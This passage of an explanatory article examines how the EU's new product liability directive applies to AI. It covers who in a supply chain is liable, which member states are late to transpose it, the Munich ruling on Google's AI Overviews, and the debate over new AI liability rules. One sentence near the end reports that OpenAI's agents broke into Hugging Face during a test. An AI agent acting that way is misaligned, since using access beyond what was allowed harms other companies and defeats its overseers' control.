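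Small changes to the facts would change the result. If the chain had used an open-weight model that its developer released outside any commercial activity, the chain would be liable and the developer would not. A cloud company that brings a Chinese model such as DeepSeek's R1 to European customers might count as its importer and so have much more responsibility than a distributor. An app store is liable only if it leads an average consumer to think that the app comes from the store or a trader under its control, and then fails to name a responsible company in time.

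Deployers that use a product under the vendor's name are generally not liable under the directive. A patient whose clinic relied on a faulty summary could sue the app maker under the directive, but would have to sue the clinic under national law, which usually requires proof of carelessness.

The lab's lawyers would probably also argue that Lina was harmed by information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In *VI v. Krone* (2021), a case under the old directive, a reader suffered a skin reaction after following an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The advice should have said minutes, but the Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. Lina could reply that a newspaper only prints advice, whereas the assistant is software that produced a dangerous answer when she ran it. Her argument seems better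 because the directive expressly covers AI systems, but no court has decided the point.

If the assistant also gave Lina the wrong deadline for returning a €600 drill and she lost the money, the directive would not cover that loss. It compensates people only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. Her lost wages are covered because they result from an injury, but the €600 is a purely financial loss. She would have to rely on contract or consumer law, much as Jake Moffatt relied on other law against Air Canada. The directive also excludes discrimination and breaches of privacy unless they cause one of the listed kinds of damage, so it would not help a rejected job applicant like Derek Mobley.

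Companies cannot claim under it at all. A deployer that loses customers because its AI failed has only its contract and national law.

### Which countries are late

A directive works through national laws, which all 27 member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith counted only three that had finished:

| Progress in late summer 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Finished | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
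| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps only | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Some of these countries have probably finished since then. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to finish in the autumn. If a country is late, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. The person may also be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

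The national laws will also differ. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Germany is keeping this defence for most products, while Finland excludes it. The difference could matter a lot for AI, because developers may argue that nobody could have predicted what a model would do.

### The Munich ruling on Google's AI summaries

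A German case that became widely known in June 2026 shows how much existing law can do without the directive. Google's search engine puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above some results. When somebody typed the name of a Munich publisher's online shop, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview for that search answered "yes" and described subscription traps and other dubious practices. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies, although none of the linked pages connected them.

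In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, Munich's regional court ordered Google to stop making most of these claims about the publisher and a related company. Search engines are usually responsible for other people's web pages only after somebody reports an obvious violation. The court held that this protection did not apply, because the overview was Google's own statement. Google had chosen to offer the AI and controlled its algorithms, and it could have compared the overview with the pages behind it.

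Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the overview read as a complete answer and gave users no reason to check it. It added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. AI vendors rely on much the same argument as Google when their contracts require customers to check the output.

*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the court's theory of liability as unusual. The theory's reach is still uncertain. The ruling was an interim order about two companies' reputations and awarded no damages. The publishers had complained to Google before they sued, so the court did not have to decide whether Google must check its overviews before anyone complains. The law firm SKW Schwarz compares the judgment with another German decision that took a different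 approach. Google told The Decoder that its overviews are designed to "reflect" what is already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). Google also said it would appeal (*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

The security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the ruling because liability gives companies a reason to be accurate. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) cites tests in which about 10% of overviews contained mistakes and estimates that Google produces 16,000 faulty overviews every second. The true number must be lower, because the estimate assumes that every Google search produces an overview. Schneier accepts that most of the errors are harmless.

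### The dispute over new AI liability rules

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove claims based on a company's fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how members of the European Parliament debated on 22 October 2026 whether to bring it back.

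Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in somebody's house, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. The new product liability directive already covers that kind of harm. Van Sparrentak has a stronger case for a law that covers testing and development.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and under the directive a manufacturer is not liable if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Hugging Face could not claim in any case, because it is a company. According to Uuk, several members of the Parliament think such incidents reveal gaps in the law that leave people and businesses exposed. Even OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

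Arba Kokalari, the Swedish centre-right member who led the Parliament's work on the July amendment, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook and that parts of it are not yet in force. She said the Socialists and Greens seemed to be living on "a completely different planet". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has also said that the Act is enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents. But Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, has criticised the Commission for enforcing the Act too weakly.

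Kokalari's argument is stronger on prevention than on compensation. Fines that the Commission's AI Office imposes under the Act go into the EU's budget, not to the victims. The Munich court likewise found that the publishers could do nothing under the Act except complain to a regulator.

A better argument for waiting is that no court has yet applied the new directive, and national law may fill some of the gaps. The Munich publishers won under Germany's civil code, which dates from 1900. But they only wanted Google to stop, so they did not have to prove fault or financial loss. A company seeking compensation for an AI agent's attack would usually have to prove both.
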